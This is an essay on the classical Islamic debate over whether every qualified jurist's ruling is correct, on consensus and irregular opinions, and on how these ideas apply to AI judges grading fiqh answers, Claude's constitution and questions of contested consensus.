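Evidence is definitive (*qat'i*) if it leaves no room for doubt and presumptive (*zanni*) if it only makes a conclusion probable. A text can be definitive in its transmission and presumptive in its meaning. No jurist doubts that the verse about the three *quru'* belongs to the Qur'an, but the word has two meanings, so any conclusion about the length of the wait is presumptive. A hadith that only a few people transmitted is usually presumptive even if its wording is clear.

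The dispute over whether more than one answer can be correct concerns only questions with presumptive evidence. According to Moosa's *The Legal Philosophy of al-Ghazali* (1995), al-Ghazali held in *al-Mustasfa*, his late work on legal theory, that a question is open to ijtihad if no decisive evidence settles it. That excludes the basic questions of theology, the foundations of legal theory (such as whether consensus has authority) and some rules of law, including the duty to pray five times a day and the ban on wine. In his view, each of these questions has one correct answer, and a person who gets it wrong sins.

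At least one early jurist seems to have gone further by applying the idea that every mujtahid is correct to theology. IslamOnline's *هل كل مجتهد مصيب* ("Is every mujtahid correct?") traces the idea to 'Ubayd Allah al-'Anbari, an eighth-century jurist from Basra, and quotes him as saying that believers in free will and believers in compulsion were both right, since both had a basis in the Qur'an. He may have meant only that an honest inquirer escapes blame, not that both beliefs were true. Namazi's *Ijtihad* cites the Twelver jurist 'Allama al-Hilli (died 1325), who read him this way. "Correct" can mean either "true" or "blameless", and some of the later argument depends on which one a writer means.

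### The two doctrines and their supporters

According to the doctrine of *takhti'a*, an open question has one correct answer, and God excuses a qualified jurist who misses it. According to *taswib*, every qualified jurist who does his best is correct. Historians call these fallibilism and infallibilism.

Twelver Shia jurists have consistently held takhti'a, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ejtehād*. Their early theorists boasted of a law based on certainty and saw taswib as a Sunni excuse for many conflicting rulings. Many Sunnis also held takhti'a. Namazi lists al-Amidi and Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini among them. The Shafi'i jurist Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi (died 1083) took the same side in his handbook *al-Luma'*, as did al-Shatibi (died 1388), a Maliki from Granada.

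Al-Ghazali defended taswib and said he was following the theologian al-Baqillani (died 1013). Several leaders of the Mu'tazila, a school of theology known for its confidence in reason, also held this view. Moosa places the Mu'tazila among the opponents of taswib, but Encyclopaedia Iranica and the names Namazi takes from al-Amidi are evidence against this.

It is unclear which side was larger. Moosa and Namazi report that most Sunnis held taswib, but *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) reports that most held takhti'a. Both sides also claimed the founders of the legal schools as supporters. Al-Baqillani said he would not count al-Shafi'i as a legal theorist if al-Shafi'i had not accepted taswib. In a story Namazi retells, the twelfth-century Hanafi al-Kasani was debating another Hanafi in Anatolia. When his opponent said that Abu Hanifa had thought every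 mujtahid correct, al-Kasani raised his whip to strike him.

Each camp was divided. Some supporters of takhti'a thought God had left no clues to His ruling, so that finding it was like stumbling on buried treasure. Others thought there were clues but disagreed about how strong they were. Bishr al-Marisi (died 833) considered the evidence definitive and concluded that a jurist who missed the ruling had sinned, a position al-Ghazali thought extreme. Supporters of taswib disagreed about whether there was a ruling to find, and al-Ghazali thought there was none.

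### The report of the two rewards

The best-known argument for takhti'a starts from a hadith in which the Prophet promises two rewards to a jurist who reaches the correct decision and one to a jurist who errs. The argument is that jurists can err only if there is a correct answer to miss, and that those who miss it receive the single reward for their effort.

A jurist who has probability p of finding the correct answer can expect

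2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

rewards. He gains by working carefully, because this raises p. But even a jurist who will probably miss has a reason to try.

Supporters of taswib can reply that the error need not be about the law. Suppose a qadi believes two lying witnesses and awards a house to a man who doesn't own it. He has still applied the right rule and done his duty. On this reading, the hadith shows that a judge can get the facts wrong, which nobody denied. Supporters can also ask why God would reward anyone for ruling against His law. The obvious answer is that He rewards the effort, not the ruling, so the hadith fits takhti'a more naturally, though it does not rule out taswib.

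Supporters of taswib also cited the Qur'an, where David and Solomon judge a case about sheep that strayed into a field. God makes Solomon understand the case, but adds that He gave both men judgment and knowledge. Supporters argued that this could not be true if David had been wrong. Al-Amidi answered that the knowledge might be knowledge of legal method, and that someone who knows legal method can still get a case wrong. The passage is also awkward for taswib because it singles out Solomon as the one who understood.

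They also cited a report in which the Prophet compares his companions to stars, any of whom will guide those who follow. They argued that since the companions disagreed with each other, conflicting opinions must all be sound guidance. The modern Shia scholar Rida Sadr, whom Namazi summarises, replied that the report is weak and that taking a companion's word that companions are sound guides is circular. He also objected that the report would make the most ignorant companion as good a guide as the most learned.

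### Forbidden and permitted at once

Supporters of takhti'a also argued that taswib is contradictory. If Abu Hanifa permits a drink that al-Shafi'i forbids, and both are correct, then drinking it is both permitted and forbidden.

Al-Ghazali replied that a presumptive ruling is relative to the jurist. His answer is easier to see with some notation. Let R(q) be the ruling on question q. If R(q) is both "permitted" and "forbidden", that is a contradiction. But if the ruling also depends on the jurist j, it should be R(q, j), and there is nothing contradictory about

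R(q, Abu Hanifa) = permitted and R(q, al-Shafi'i) = forbidden

Islamic law already has rulings that vary with the person. Meat from an animal that died by itself is forbidden to someone with other food and permitted to someone who would otherwise starve. Al-Ghazali added that rulings apply to acts, not objects. Strictly speaking, the law forbids eating pork, although people say that pork itself is forbidden. Someone who forgets this may think that two jurists are assigning incompatible properties to the same thing.

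Al-Ghazali supported the reply with an account of presumptive evidence. Definitive evidence proves its conclusion to anyone who understands it, but presumptive evidence is only a sign, and signs affect people differently. He compared this to two people looking at a picture that one finds beautiful and the other ugly. Abu Bakr, for example, paid all soldiers the same stipend, while 'Umar favoured paying them by merit. Moosa explains that, in al-Ghazali's view, each understood the other's argument but remained unconvinced because of his own character and circumstances. Abu Bakr was absorbed in the next world, and 'Umar was concerned with politics and the public interest.

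The comparison works well for soldiers' pay, where two sensible rulers might weigh equality and merit differently. It works less well when jurists disagree about whether the Prophet said something, because that doesn't depend on anybody's temperament. For example, if Ibn Taymiyya was right that 'Ali gave his opinion about the pregnant widow's wait without ever having heard the report about Subay'a, it is more natural to say that 'Ali was missing a fact than that the law was different for him.

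Relative rulings can also conflict in practice. Moosa notes that al-Ghazali discusses a male mujtahid who marries a female one. Suppose they quarrel, and the husband says something he considers a revocable divorce but she considers a final one. His ijtihad allows him to take her back, but hers requires her to refuse. The two rulings do not contradict each other, but the couple cannot live by both and will need a qadi. They would have the same problem under takhti'a, because even if only one of them is right, each has to act on his or her own conclusion until the court decides.

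Aron Zysow, a historian of Islamic legal theory whose objections Namazi lists, thought that taswib looks unsystematic from a lay person's point of view. A jurist's own assessment of the evidence makes a ruling correct for him, but a lay person has no such assessment, so she cannot use the doctrine to determine which of two correct rulings applies to her.

### What a jurist looks for

If God has no ruling on an open question, it is hard to say what a jurist is trying to find. Bernard Weiss, another historian of Islamic law, asked what the mujtahid was "striving for in the first place". Al-Ghazali held that the ruling is whatever the jurist comes to think most probable. But a probability is normally the probability that something is true. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has malaria assumes there is a fact about whether the patient has it. A jurist who thinks a prayer is probably prescribed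 seems to make the same assumption about the prayer, but al-Ghazali denied that there was any such fact before the jurist reached his conclusion.

Some supporters of taswib answered that jurists look for the "most fitting" ruling (*al-ashbah*), the one God would have given if He had given one. This answer brings taswib very close to takhti'a, because a jurist can fail to find that ruling. The two camps would then disagree only about his duty. Supporters of takhti'a would call a jurist who missed the ruling mistaken but excused, while these supporters of taswib would call him correct because God had required him only to search.

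Analogy raises a related problem. A jurist who forbids a new drink by analogy with wine must first find out why wine is forbidden. *Methodological Implications of al-Ghazali’s View on the Truth and Fallacy of Ijtihad* argues that al-Ghazali's case for taswib conflicts with his own account of how jurists establish such reasons, and that he unintentionally supported Ibn Hazm, who rejected analogy altogether.

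In *al-Muwafaqat*, his main work on legal theory, al-Shatibi argued that the law has a single answer to every question, however much jurists disagree. The Qur'an tells Muslims to refer their disputes to God and the Prophet, which he thought would be pointless if both sides could be right. He also pointed out that jurists weigh conflicting evidence against each other (tarjih), which they would have no reason to do if both sides of a conflict could be valid.

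Al-Shāṭibī thought God had deliberately left the details of the law open to inquiry, where people can be expected to differ. Darul Tahqiq's *Imām al-Shāṭibī’s Argument for the Necessity of Following One Madhhab* paraphrases him as holding that God excuses the mistaken side because it tried to find what He intended, not because He intended the mistake. In the website's example, Hanafis and Shafi'is disagree about whether flowing blood cancels the washing before prayer. Both may follow their own rulings, but only one ruling is true.

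This argument is strong for disputes over what a text means or whether it is authentic. It is weaker when no text addresses the question and jurists are weighing benefits against harms, as with the stipends, because a jurist could look for a good answer without assuming that only one exists. Al-Ghazali claimed that God has no specific ruling on questions that no text settles, and his doctrine is most plausible for those questions. It is less plausible for the funeral prayer, where both sides are arguing about what the Prophet meant by something he did.

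Al-Ghazali wrote that he would categorically fault anyone who denied that every jurist is correct on presumptive questions. This is consistent, because he counted the foundations of legal theory, including this doctrine, among the questions with one correct answer.

### What both camps did in practice

Under either doctrine, a mujtahid who has finished his inquiry must act on his own conclusion and may not adopt a colleague's view merely because he prefers it. He must also leave the colleague free to act on his own. A supporter of taswib does this because he considers the colleague correct too, and a supporter of takhti'a does it because neither can be certain which of them is correct.

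IslamOnline's *ماذا لو ثبت يوم القيامة أن المجتهد كان مخطئا؟* ("What if it turned out on Judgment Day that the mujtahid was mistaken?") attributes to al-Shafi'i the well-known saying that his own view is right but may be wrong, and another's view is wrong but may be right. In terms of takhti'a, the speaker thinks his answer is probably true. He can give it a probability of 70% and tell people to follow it without treating someone who disagrees as a fool.

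Twelver jurists made this more precise by distinguishing two levels of rules. The actual rules are those God laid down. They cover every possible question, and the Hidden Imam, the twelfth imam, who Twelvers believe is alive but out of sight, knows them. The ostensible rules are those mujtahids work out. An ostensible rule may differ from the actual rule and still govern what people should do. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that jurists have given different explanations of what good it does to follow a rule that misses God's purpose.

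The doctrines were also useful to different people. In the tenth century, a Zaydi imam near the Caspian Sea had subjects divided between the legal teachings of two earlier imams. He calmed them by invoking taswib, which let him tell both groups that they were right. In his foreword to Zysow's *The Economy of Certainty* (2013), Robert Gleave explains that takhti'a let jurists accept the existence of other schools without accepting that all of them were right. He thinks this gave it an advantage in Central Asia, where most jurists belonged to the Hanafi school, while taswib survived in more mixed areas.

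A few practical differences remained. A supporter of takhti'a has a reason to keep arguing with a colleague who disagrees, because one of them may be leading people to the wrong answer. When a jurist changes his mind with no change in circumstances, takhti'a implies that he was wrong at least once, whereas taswib allows both rulings to have been correct when he held them. Al-Shatibi also appealed to the unity of the law to argue against lay people choosing freely among the schools, since choosing by taste is a poor way to find the true opinion if only one is true.

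### Whether the dispute matters to an AI judge

These jurists were not writing about machines, so applying their views to AI judges is an inference. If open questions have one correct answer, some of the disagreement among human raters is error, and an AI judge could in principle be more accurate than the people who check it. Measures of its agreement with those people would then understate its quality.

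Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of cases. Now suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. It matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.9 × 0.784 + 0.1 × 0.216 ≈ 73%

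of cases. Another judge that simply copied the majority would get 100% for agreement and be right less often. Anyone who believes in takhti'a should therefore be careful about treating the majority's answer as the truth.

But nobody could show that the first judge was better without knowing the correct answers, and there is no answer key for open questions of fiqh. In Twelver terms, developers can test only against ostensible rules. They could check parts of the judge's work, such as whether it quoted a hadith accurately or knew of a relevant report. A judge that passed these checks would deserve more trust in disputes that depend on a missed report, but passing them would not show which school is right about the funeral prayer.

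The raters' votes cannot show whether a question has more than one correct answer. If 70 of 100 experts say "not prescribed" and 30 say "prescribed", each expert may have had a 70% chance of finding the one correct answer, or the group may consist of 70 Hanafis and 30 Shafi'is who are all right about their own school's law. The totals on a single question would be the same either way. Votes on many questions would help distinguish the two cases, because random errors would not consistently divide experts by school. But a school can repeat the same mistake for centuries, so even a consistent split between schools would not show that both sides are correct.

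If taswib is right, the law is R(q, j), a table with an entry for each jurist, and a judge with one reference answer keeps one entry and discards the rest. Storing a reference answer for each school, as FiqhQA does, keeps much more of the table. But taswib does not allow a judge to reward whichever answer it favours. Al-Ghazali's doctrine makes a ruling correct for a qualified jurist who has worked through the evidence. A language model's preference for Hanafi answers, picked up from its training data, does not meet that condition because it is not the result of a jurist's ijtihad.

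For most answers that a judge would have to grade, the two doctrines lead to the same assessment:

| The model's answer | If one answer is correct | If every qualified jurist is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslims don't have to pray five times a day." | False | False |
| "Al-Shafi'i did not prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person." | False | False |
| "In the Hanafi school, it is not prescribed." | True | True |
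| "The Hanafis are right about it and the Shafi'is are wrong." | Possibly true, but nobody can be certain | False |
| "The Hanafis and the Shafi'is are both right about it." | False | True |

An AI judge can therefore grade statements about what the schools teach without taking a side, and it can reject answers that contradict definitive evidence. Under either doctrine, it should not treat a correct statement of Shafi'i law like a misquotation. A supporter of taswib thinks the ruling is correct, while a supporter of takhti'a thinks it may be correct and would excuse the jurist if it were wrong.

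A developer who believes in takhti'a, and is fairly sure which school is right, would still need to score both schools' answers equally to keep the model able to state the other view. If the judge followed the hadith and gave 2 points for the answer the developer thinks correct and 1 for the other school's answer, as an excused mistake, training would teach the model to avoid the excused answer as firmly as if it had scored nothing. The penalty of a tenth of a point in the earlier funeral prayer example has the same effect.

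The last two rows of the table are harder because a judge has to take a side in the classical dispute to mark those answers. Chatbots can unintentionally enter the same dispute by telling users that "both views are valid". Most jurists in both camps would accept that statement if it means a Muslim may follow either school's ruling, but al-Shatibi would have called it a mistake if it means that both rulings are true. A rubric that requires "recognition that both views are valid" should specify which meaning applies, or the judge will have to guess.

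## Who decides which disagreements are legitimate

Al-Ghazali and his opponents argued only about open questions, and an AI judge that accepts several answers must likewise do so only on open questions. Someone has to decide which questions are open, and jurists disagreed about that too.

### The classical tests and irregular opinions

To count as legitimate disagreement, an opinion must meet three conditions: a qualified jurist holds it, no decisive text contradicts it, and no earlier consensus rules it out. Both main positions on the funeral prayer for an absent person meet all three. A preacher with no legal training is not a qualified jurist, however many followers he has.

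The difficult cases are opinions that a qualified jurist really held but that most others refuse to count as legitimate. Jurists call such an opinion irregular (*shadhdh*), but they define the word differently. Some apply it to a jurist who disagrees with all the others. Al-Ghazali applied it only to someone who leaves an agreement after joining it, so it doesn't cover a jurist who never agreed. Ibn Hazm (died 1064), of the literalist Zahiri school, said that an opinion is irregular if it departs from the truth, even if everyone on earth holds it. To apply his definition, an outsider would already need to know the truth.

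For accidental killing, for example, the four Sunni schools set the compensation for a woman at half that for a man. Two early scholars, Ibn 'Ulayya and al-Asamm, reportedly set the two amounts equal. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (died 1223) recorded their view and called it irregular because he thought it contradicted the Prophet's practice and a consensus of his companions. In the twentieth century, Mahmud Shaltut, who became head of al-Azhar in Cairo, defended equal compensation.

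Al-Shatibi thought that a scholar's slip should not count as a position in a disagreement, but that nobody should disparage the scholar for it. An AI judge can similarly separate an opinion from the report of it. It can accept "Ibn 'Ulayya reportedly set equal compensation" as a true statement about legal history, but treat "Islamic law sets equal compensation", with nothing added, as misleading about what the schools teach.

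### No censure in matters of disagreement

A well-known maxim is that there is no censure in matters of disagreement (*la inkar fi masa'il al-khilaf*). Under this maxim, for example, a Shafi'i should not rebuke a Hanafi for staying away from the funeral prayer. Al-Nawawi argued that the maxim holds whether one thinks every qualified jurist is correct or only one is.

The maxim has exceptions. Al-Suyuti (died 1505), who compiled the legal maxims of the Shafi'i school, allowed censure when the opinion rests on very weak evidence, when the case comes before a judge who must apply his own doctrine, and when the person objecting has a right at stake.

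Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim (died 1350) thought that people who quoted the maxim had confused matters of disagreement (*khilaf*) with matters of ijtihad. A matter of disagreement is any question on which somebody has disagreed, while a matter of ijtihad is one on which no clear text or early consensus obliges everyone to take a particular side. The two scholars accepted the maxim only for matters of ijtihad. On other questions, they said, a Muslim should object to the mistaken opinion even if a great jurist held it.

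Ibn al-Qayyim listed disputes in which he thought one side was certainly right. One was the pregnant widow's waiting period, on which the four schools agree with him. His list also included the rule that a Muslim is not executed for killing an unbeliever, but Hanafis allow the execution of a Muslim who murders a non-Muslim living under Muslim protection. They know the hadith that Ibn al-Qayyim relied on, and they take "unbeliever" in it to mean an enemy at war with the Muslims.

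The test of a decisive text can exclude the established opinion of one of the four schools, depending on who applies it. Ibn al-Qayyim had good reason to insist on some such test, because without one any written opinion would count as legitimate. But whether a text is decisive is itself a matter of judgement, and the Hanafis judged this text differently.

### Whose agreement makes a consensus

Jurists disagreed about whose agreement counts as consensus, so checking for consensus takes more than finding out what they said. Malik gave special authority to the agreement of the scholars of Medina. The Zahiris recognised only the consensus of the Prophet's companions. Al-Ghazali required the whole community to agree on the basic principles of religion, but only the scholars to agree on the details of law. For Twelvers, an agreement has authority only if it reveals the opinion of an infallible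 imam.

They also disagreed about whether one dissenter can prevent a consensus. Suppose a woman dies and leaves a husband and two full sisters. The Qur'an gives the husband half and the sisters two thirds, but

1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6

which is more than she owned. Most companions reduced every share in proportion, so that the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7. Ibn 'Abbas rejected this and gave the husband his full half, which leaves half for the sisters. If unanimity is necessary, his dissent kept the question open. If a large majority is enough, as some jurists thought, his answer was an error from the start. The four Sunni schools follow the majority, and the Twelvers reject proportional reduction to this day.

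Excluding dissenters is another way to reach unanimity. Al-Juwayni (died 1085), who taught al-Ghazali, did not count the Zahiris when determining consensus because they rejected legal analogy, which he considered essential to a jurist's work. But a theorist who disqualifies everyone who disagrees with him will always find a consensus among those who remain.

Even with a fixed list of jurists, somebody has to find out what they all thought. Many supposed agreements rest on silence, where one of the Prophet's companions gave a ruling and no record survives of an objection. Al-Shafi'i is famous for the principle that one may not attribute a statement to someone who stayed silent. Ahmad ibn Hanbal reportedly called anyone who claimed a consensus a liar, because people might have disagreed without the claimant knowing. Ahmad preferred to say "I know of no disagreement".

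A small calculation shows how much difference that wording makes. Imagine 2,000 qualified jurists, of whom 20 dissent, and a researcher who reads 100 of the 2,000, chosen at random. Each dissenter has a 95% chance of being among those he doesn't read, so the chance that he misses all 20 is about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A scholar who has read only a sample of jurists could honestly report that he knew of no disagreement, even if one jurist in a hundred disagreed. A language model is also trained on only a sample of what jurists wrote, and the sample is not random, since famous and translated books are easier to find online.

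Ibn Hazm compiled a book of points on which he considered the consensus certain, and Ibn Taymiyya wrote a critique citing disagreement on some of them. Ibn Taymiyya also thought that agreement after the companions' time was very hard to verify. The historian Wael Hallaq estimates that consensus covered less than 1% of classical law. Consensus therefore settles core rules, such as the five daily prayers, but leaves most questions in a fiqh exam to the other two tests.

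### A boundary that moved

In classical Islamic law, a husband may divorce his wife and take her back twice. After a third divorce, he may not remarry her unless she has married another man and that marriage has also ended. Jurists disagree about a husband who says "I divorce you three times" in one breath. If the words count as three divorces, the marriage is over, but if they count as one, he can take her back during her waiting period.

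When a husband pronounces three divorces at once, the four Sunni schools count three. The main evidence for counting one is a report from Ibn 'Abbas, in Muslim's collection, that such a divorce counted as one under the Prophet, under Abu Bakr and in the first two years of 'Umar's rule. 'Umar then said that people were being hasty in a matter where they had been given time, and he enforced all three. Defenders of the schools' position argue that the companions accepted 'Umar's decision, so there is a consensus. They add that Ibn 'Abbas himself gave fatwas counting three.

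Ibn Taymiyya held that the words count as one divorce. He took 'Umar's decision to be a penalty meant to discourage hasty divorces, and he thought later authorities could drop the penalty if it did more harm than good. He also denied that there was a consensus, since he knew of early Muslims who had counted them as one. His grandfather, a leading Hanbali, had sometimes privately given the same fatwa.

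In 1318 the Mamluk sultan told Ibn Taymiyya to stop giving fatwas on divorce oaths, in which a man swears that his wife is divorced if, say, he enters a certain house. Ibn Taymiyya thought that a man who broke such an oath could usually atone for it and stay married. He carried on, and in 1320 the authorities locked him in the citadel of Damascus for about five months. The official charge concerned the oaths, but his opponents also attacked his view that three divorces at once count as one. Even Ibn al-Humam, a Hanafi who was relaxed about following the easiest opinion, wrote more than a century later that a judge's ruling to that effect would have no force, because the question was not open to ijtihad.

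Egypt's Law No. 25 of 1929 adopted both of Ibn Taymiyya's positions. A divorce that a man pronounces with a number counts as one, and a conditional divorce has no effect if he meant it only to make someone do or avoid something. Syria, Morocco and Iraq passed similar rules on the triple divorce in the 1950s. India went further in 2019 and made the instant triple divorce void and a crime. Many jurists still hold that a triple divorce counts as three. A majority of Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars decided this in 1973, though a minority that included Ibn Baz, later grand mufti, disagreed.

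Legislators in 1929 had the same texts as jurists in 1320, but they wanted fewer sudden divorces, and Ibn Taymiyya's well-argued opinion would allow this. They could use it because people had copied it even while others called it illegitimate. If an AI judge had trained models in 1320 to avoid this opinion, it would have helped to remove an answer that later became law. The statute doesn't prove that Ibn Taymiyya was right, because a parliament is not a body of mujtahids and governments can also revive bad opinions.

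A reference answer on this question needs to specify a place and a date as well as a school. "It counts as three" correctly states the four Sunni schools' position, but it is wrong for a woman in Cairo asking whether the state still considers her married.

### The Amman Message

A list of recognised schools is easier to apply than a theory of decisive texts. The best-known modern list comes from the Amman Message, which King Abdullah II of Jordan launched in 2004. He asked 24 senior scholars who counts as a Muslim, whether anyone may declare a Muslim an apostate, and who may give fatwas. In July 2005 about 200 scholars from some 50 countries met in Amman and agreed on answers. They recognised eight schools: the four Sunni ones, the Ja'fari and Zaydi schools of Shia law, the Ibadi school, which is strongest in Oman, and the Zahiri school. They also declared that nobody may give a fatwa without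 the qualifications the schools require.

The choice of which schools to include can decide whether a question counts as disputed. A test with one reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools, as in FiqhQA, would record no dispute about the triple divorce, because all four count it as three divorces. Adding the Ja'fari school, which counts it as one at most, would introduce a disagreement.

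The scholars in Amman wanted to stop Muslims from declaring one another apostates, so their list is a rough tool for grading legal opinions. An AI judge can use it to confirm that Ja'fari law belongs in the answer, but not to determine whether a particular opinion within Ja'fari law is established or irregular. The list also depends on who drew it up. A king called the meeting, and the list does not name the Isma'ilis, although the Aga Khan, who led the largest Isma'ili community, wrote in support and placed his followers close to the Ja'fari school. Still, the list is public and short, and scholars from many rival groups endorsed it. Most developers could not say the same of their own idea of a reasonable answer.

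### Consensus in Claude's constitution

In April 2026 Kadous proposed that Anthropic build the distinction between legitimate disagreement and consensus into Claude's constitution. He says he uses the Arabic terms "by analogy", since strictly they apply only to jurists and questions of Islamic law. He sees a conflict between Claude's instructions to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself and to be honest when honesty takes courage. He thinks Anthropic gives Claude no way to tell which instruction should take priority.

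Under the test he proposes, Claude should be humble and present the different positions if several are sound. If independent authorities have reached the same conclusion on documented evidence, Claude should state that conclusion plainly, because presenting the question as open would be false balance.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) is closer to this than his criticism suggests. Anthropic writes that Claude should "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and stay factually accurate on sensitive topics. It also counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy" as a breach of honesty. The duty to present several perspectives therefore already depends on whether a consensus exists, and Kadous adds a way to recognise consensus.

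Anthropic's approach and Kadous's test differ on how much to trust authorities. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". A model that followed Kadous's test would give more weight to agreement among such bodies.

Vaccine safety, one of Kadous's two examples, suits his test well. Whether the benefits of vaccines outweigh their risks is mainly an empirical question. Decades of trials, regulatory reviews and population studies provide evidence on it, and different research groups can check one another's results. Political objections to the conclusion don't weaken the experts' evidence. A model's answer would still have to specify the vaccine and the patients, since a vaccine that is right for most people can be wrong for someone with a severe allergy to it.

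### The Gaza example

Kadous's other example is whether Israel's actions in Gaza are genocide. He argues that the question has moved from legitimate disagreement to effective consensus, and that it is epistemic cowardice for a model to present two sides. He cites three orders and an advisory opinion issued between January and July 2024 by the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. He also cites Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a UN special rapporteur and a UN commission of inquiry. Israel rejects the charge of genocide and says it has been fighting Hamas in self-defence.

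One reply is that the court has not decided the question. The orders are provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights while a case continues. To issue them, the court had to find that it probably had jurisdiction, that the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible, and that there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It did not have to find that Israel had committed genocide, which requires proof of an intent to destroy a protected group in whole or in part. The advisory opinion dealt with a separate matter, the legality of Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, which the UN General Assembly had referred to the court before the war began. (Kadous gives the vote that the occupation was unlawful as 14–1. It was 11–4, and the 14–1 vote concerned an end to new settlements.)

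The case is still far from a judgment. South Africa has until November 2027 to respond to Israel's arguments, and Israel's next submission is due in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). Frykberg (2026) reports in *SA boosts ICJ case while analysts blast government’s Israel coal sales ‘hypocrisy’* that South Africa has meanwhile added to its case. The court has ruled in a separate genocide case against Myanmar. The Jerusalem Post's *ICJ Myanmar genocide ruling could impact Israel's Gaza case* and Bizcommunity's *What the ICJ’s landmark genocide finding could mean* discuss that ruling as a possible precedent, but the ruling does not settle the facts about Gaza.

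The other bodies that Kadous cites found serious wrongdoing, but they did not all find the same crime either. By his description, their findings range from forced displacement and apartheid to crimes against humanity and genocide.

Defenders of Kadous can answer that lawyers and historians do not have to wait for a court before reaching a conclusion. They can add that the evidence on his side has grown, because the UN commission concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. States also have a duty to prevent genocide as soon as they learn of a serious risk, so requiring silence until the final judgment could defeat the purpose of the law. Critics respond that the commission is not a court, that Israel and its allies dispute its findings, and that qualified lawyers still disagree about intent.

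The analogy seems to have a further difficulty under Islamic law, though this is an inference. Kadous cites votes of 15–2 and 13–2 for two of the orders, which would not be a consensus for jurists who require unanimity. Even a final judgment would be more like a qadi's ruling than ijma', because it would bind Israel and South Africa in this case, but lawyers elsewhere could still think it wrong.

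A model's answer can be definite here without giving a verdict on genocide. It can include what the court ordered, which bodies have concluded that genocide took place, how Israel responds, and the fact that the court has not ruled on the merits. An AI judge could check each of those statements against documents. But if the judge's rubric requires a yes or a no, its writer has already decided whether the question is closed.

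### Reasonable pluralism

Political philosophers have a similar problem without a shared scripture. John Rawls started from what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that reasonable people in a free society will go on holding different beliefs about how to live. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even someone who had discovered the true morality therefore could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. He concludes that an AI built on a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it. He thinks the task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

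One way to find shared principles is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such a consensus is human rights. Some people support these rights because they consider human life sacred, and others because they see the rights as a contract between citizen and state or as a proven way to reduce suffering. He notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all offered justifications for human rights.

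Rawls thought reasonable people disagree because evidence conflicts, important words are vague, and people weigh considerations differently because their lives have differed. Ibn Taymiyya might have recognised this explanation. But classical Sunni jurists treated consensus (ijma') as proof that a ruling was right, since they believed the community could not agree on an error, whereas Rawls's overlapping consensus only gives people terms for living together. Each of them may still think the others are wrong about the truth.

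Rawls's limits on reasonable disagreement also differ from the limits on legitimate disagreement in Islamic law. A philosopher who sees nothing wrong with a glass of wine is a reasonable citizen for Rawls, but her view does not create a legitimate disagreement in Islamic law about wine. A qualified jurist might defend a rule that denies other citizens equal freedom, which Rawls would call unreasonable. An AI judge has to know whether it is being asked what Muslim jurists teach or what rules we could all live under, because an opinion can be legitimate as an answer to one question and not the other.

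Rawls's approach also risks excluding dissenters, because somebody has to decide who is reasonable. Gabriel raises this problem when he asks whether an AI that learns from human behaviour should ignore people who are "manifestly unethical" or unreasonable. He also thinks that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature", given the results of a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on principles such as fairness and transparency, but differed on what the principles mean and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

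### What a judge must know, and who could check it

Each test requires an AI judge to have different knowledge, and different people could check whether it does. The table below is inferred from these tests.

| Test | What the AI judge must know | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified jurist holds the opinion | Who held it, and whether other jurists accepted that person's training | Historians, using biographical dictionaries |
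| No decisive text contradicts it | All the relevant texts, how reliable they are, and how each school reads them | Jurists and hadith specialists from more than one school |
| No consensus rules it out | Whose agreement counts, and whether anyone qualified dissented earlier | Anyone who can produce an earlier dissenter |
| A recognised school teaches it | Which list of schools applies, and each school's established opinion | Jurists of that school |
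| A statute adopts it | The country and the date | Local lawyers |
| Independent authorities agree (Kadous) | What each body decided, on which question and at what stage | Specialists with no stake in the dispute |
| People with different beliefs could accept it (Rawls, Gabriel) | What people in many societies would accept, and whether they still accept it after seeing it in practice | Survey researchers and public assemblies |

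A single document can refute a claim of consensus, but no number of agreeing jurists can prove it, because the next manuscript may contain a dissent. It is much harder to check whether a text is decisive. A Hanafi and a Hanbali may reach opposite conclusions about the same hadith, and a developer who hires only one of them won't learn that they disagree.

Developers who ask the public instead of experts also have to choose how to measure agreement. In an early experiment, Anthropic trained a small model on principles that members of the public had written and voted on. The company left out statements that lacked agreement across opinion groups, including one that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty first. Polis, the voting software in that experiment, can measure agreement across groups by multiplying the share of supporters in each group. If 70%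 of each of two equal groups support a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If everyone in one group and 40% of the other support it, overall support is still 70%, but the score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. The measure protects the smaller or less enthusiastic group, but it doesn't show whether a statement is true, and a well-organised group could keep an established fact off the list by voting against it.

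At present, the company that trains a model mostly decides which disagreements are legitimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic does not explain who is in charge of changing the constitution or who must approve the changes. Governments also put pressure on companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on political even-handedness while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure changed Claude's answers without seeing which questions the company treated as open before and after.

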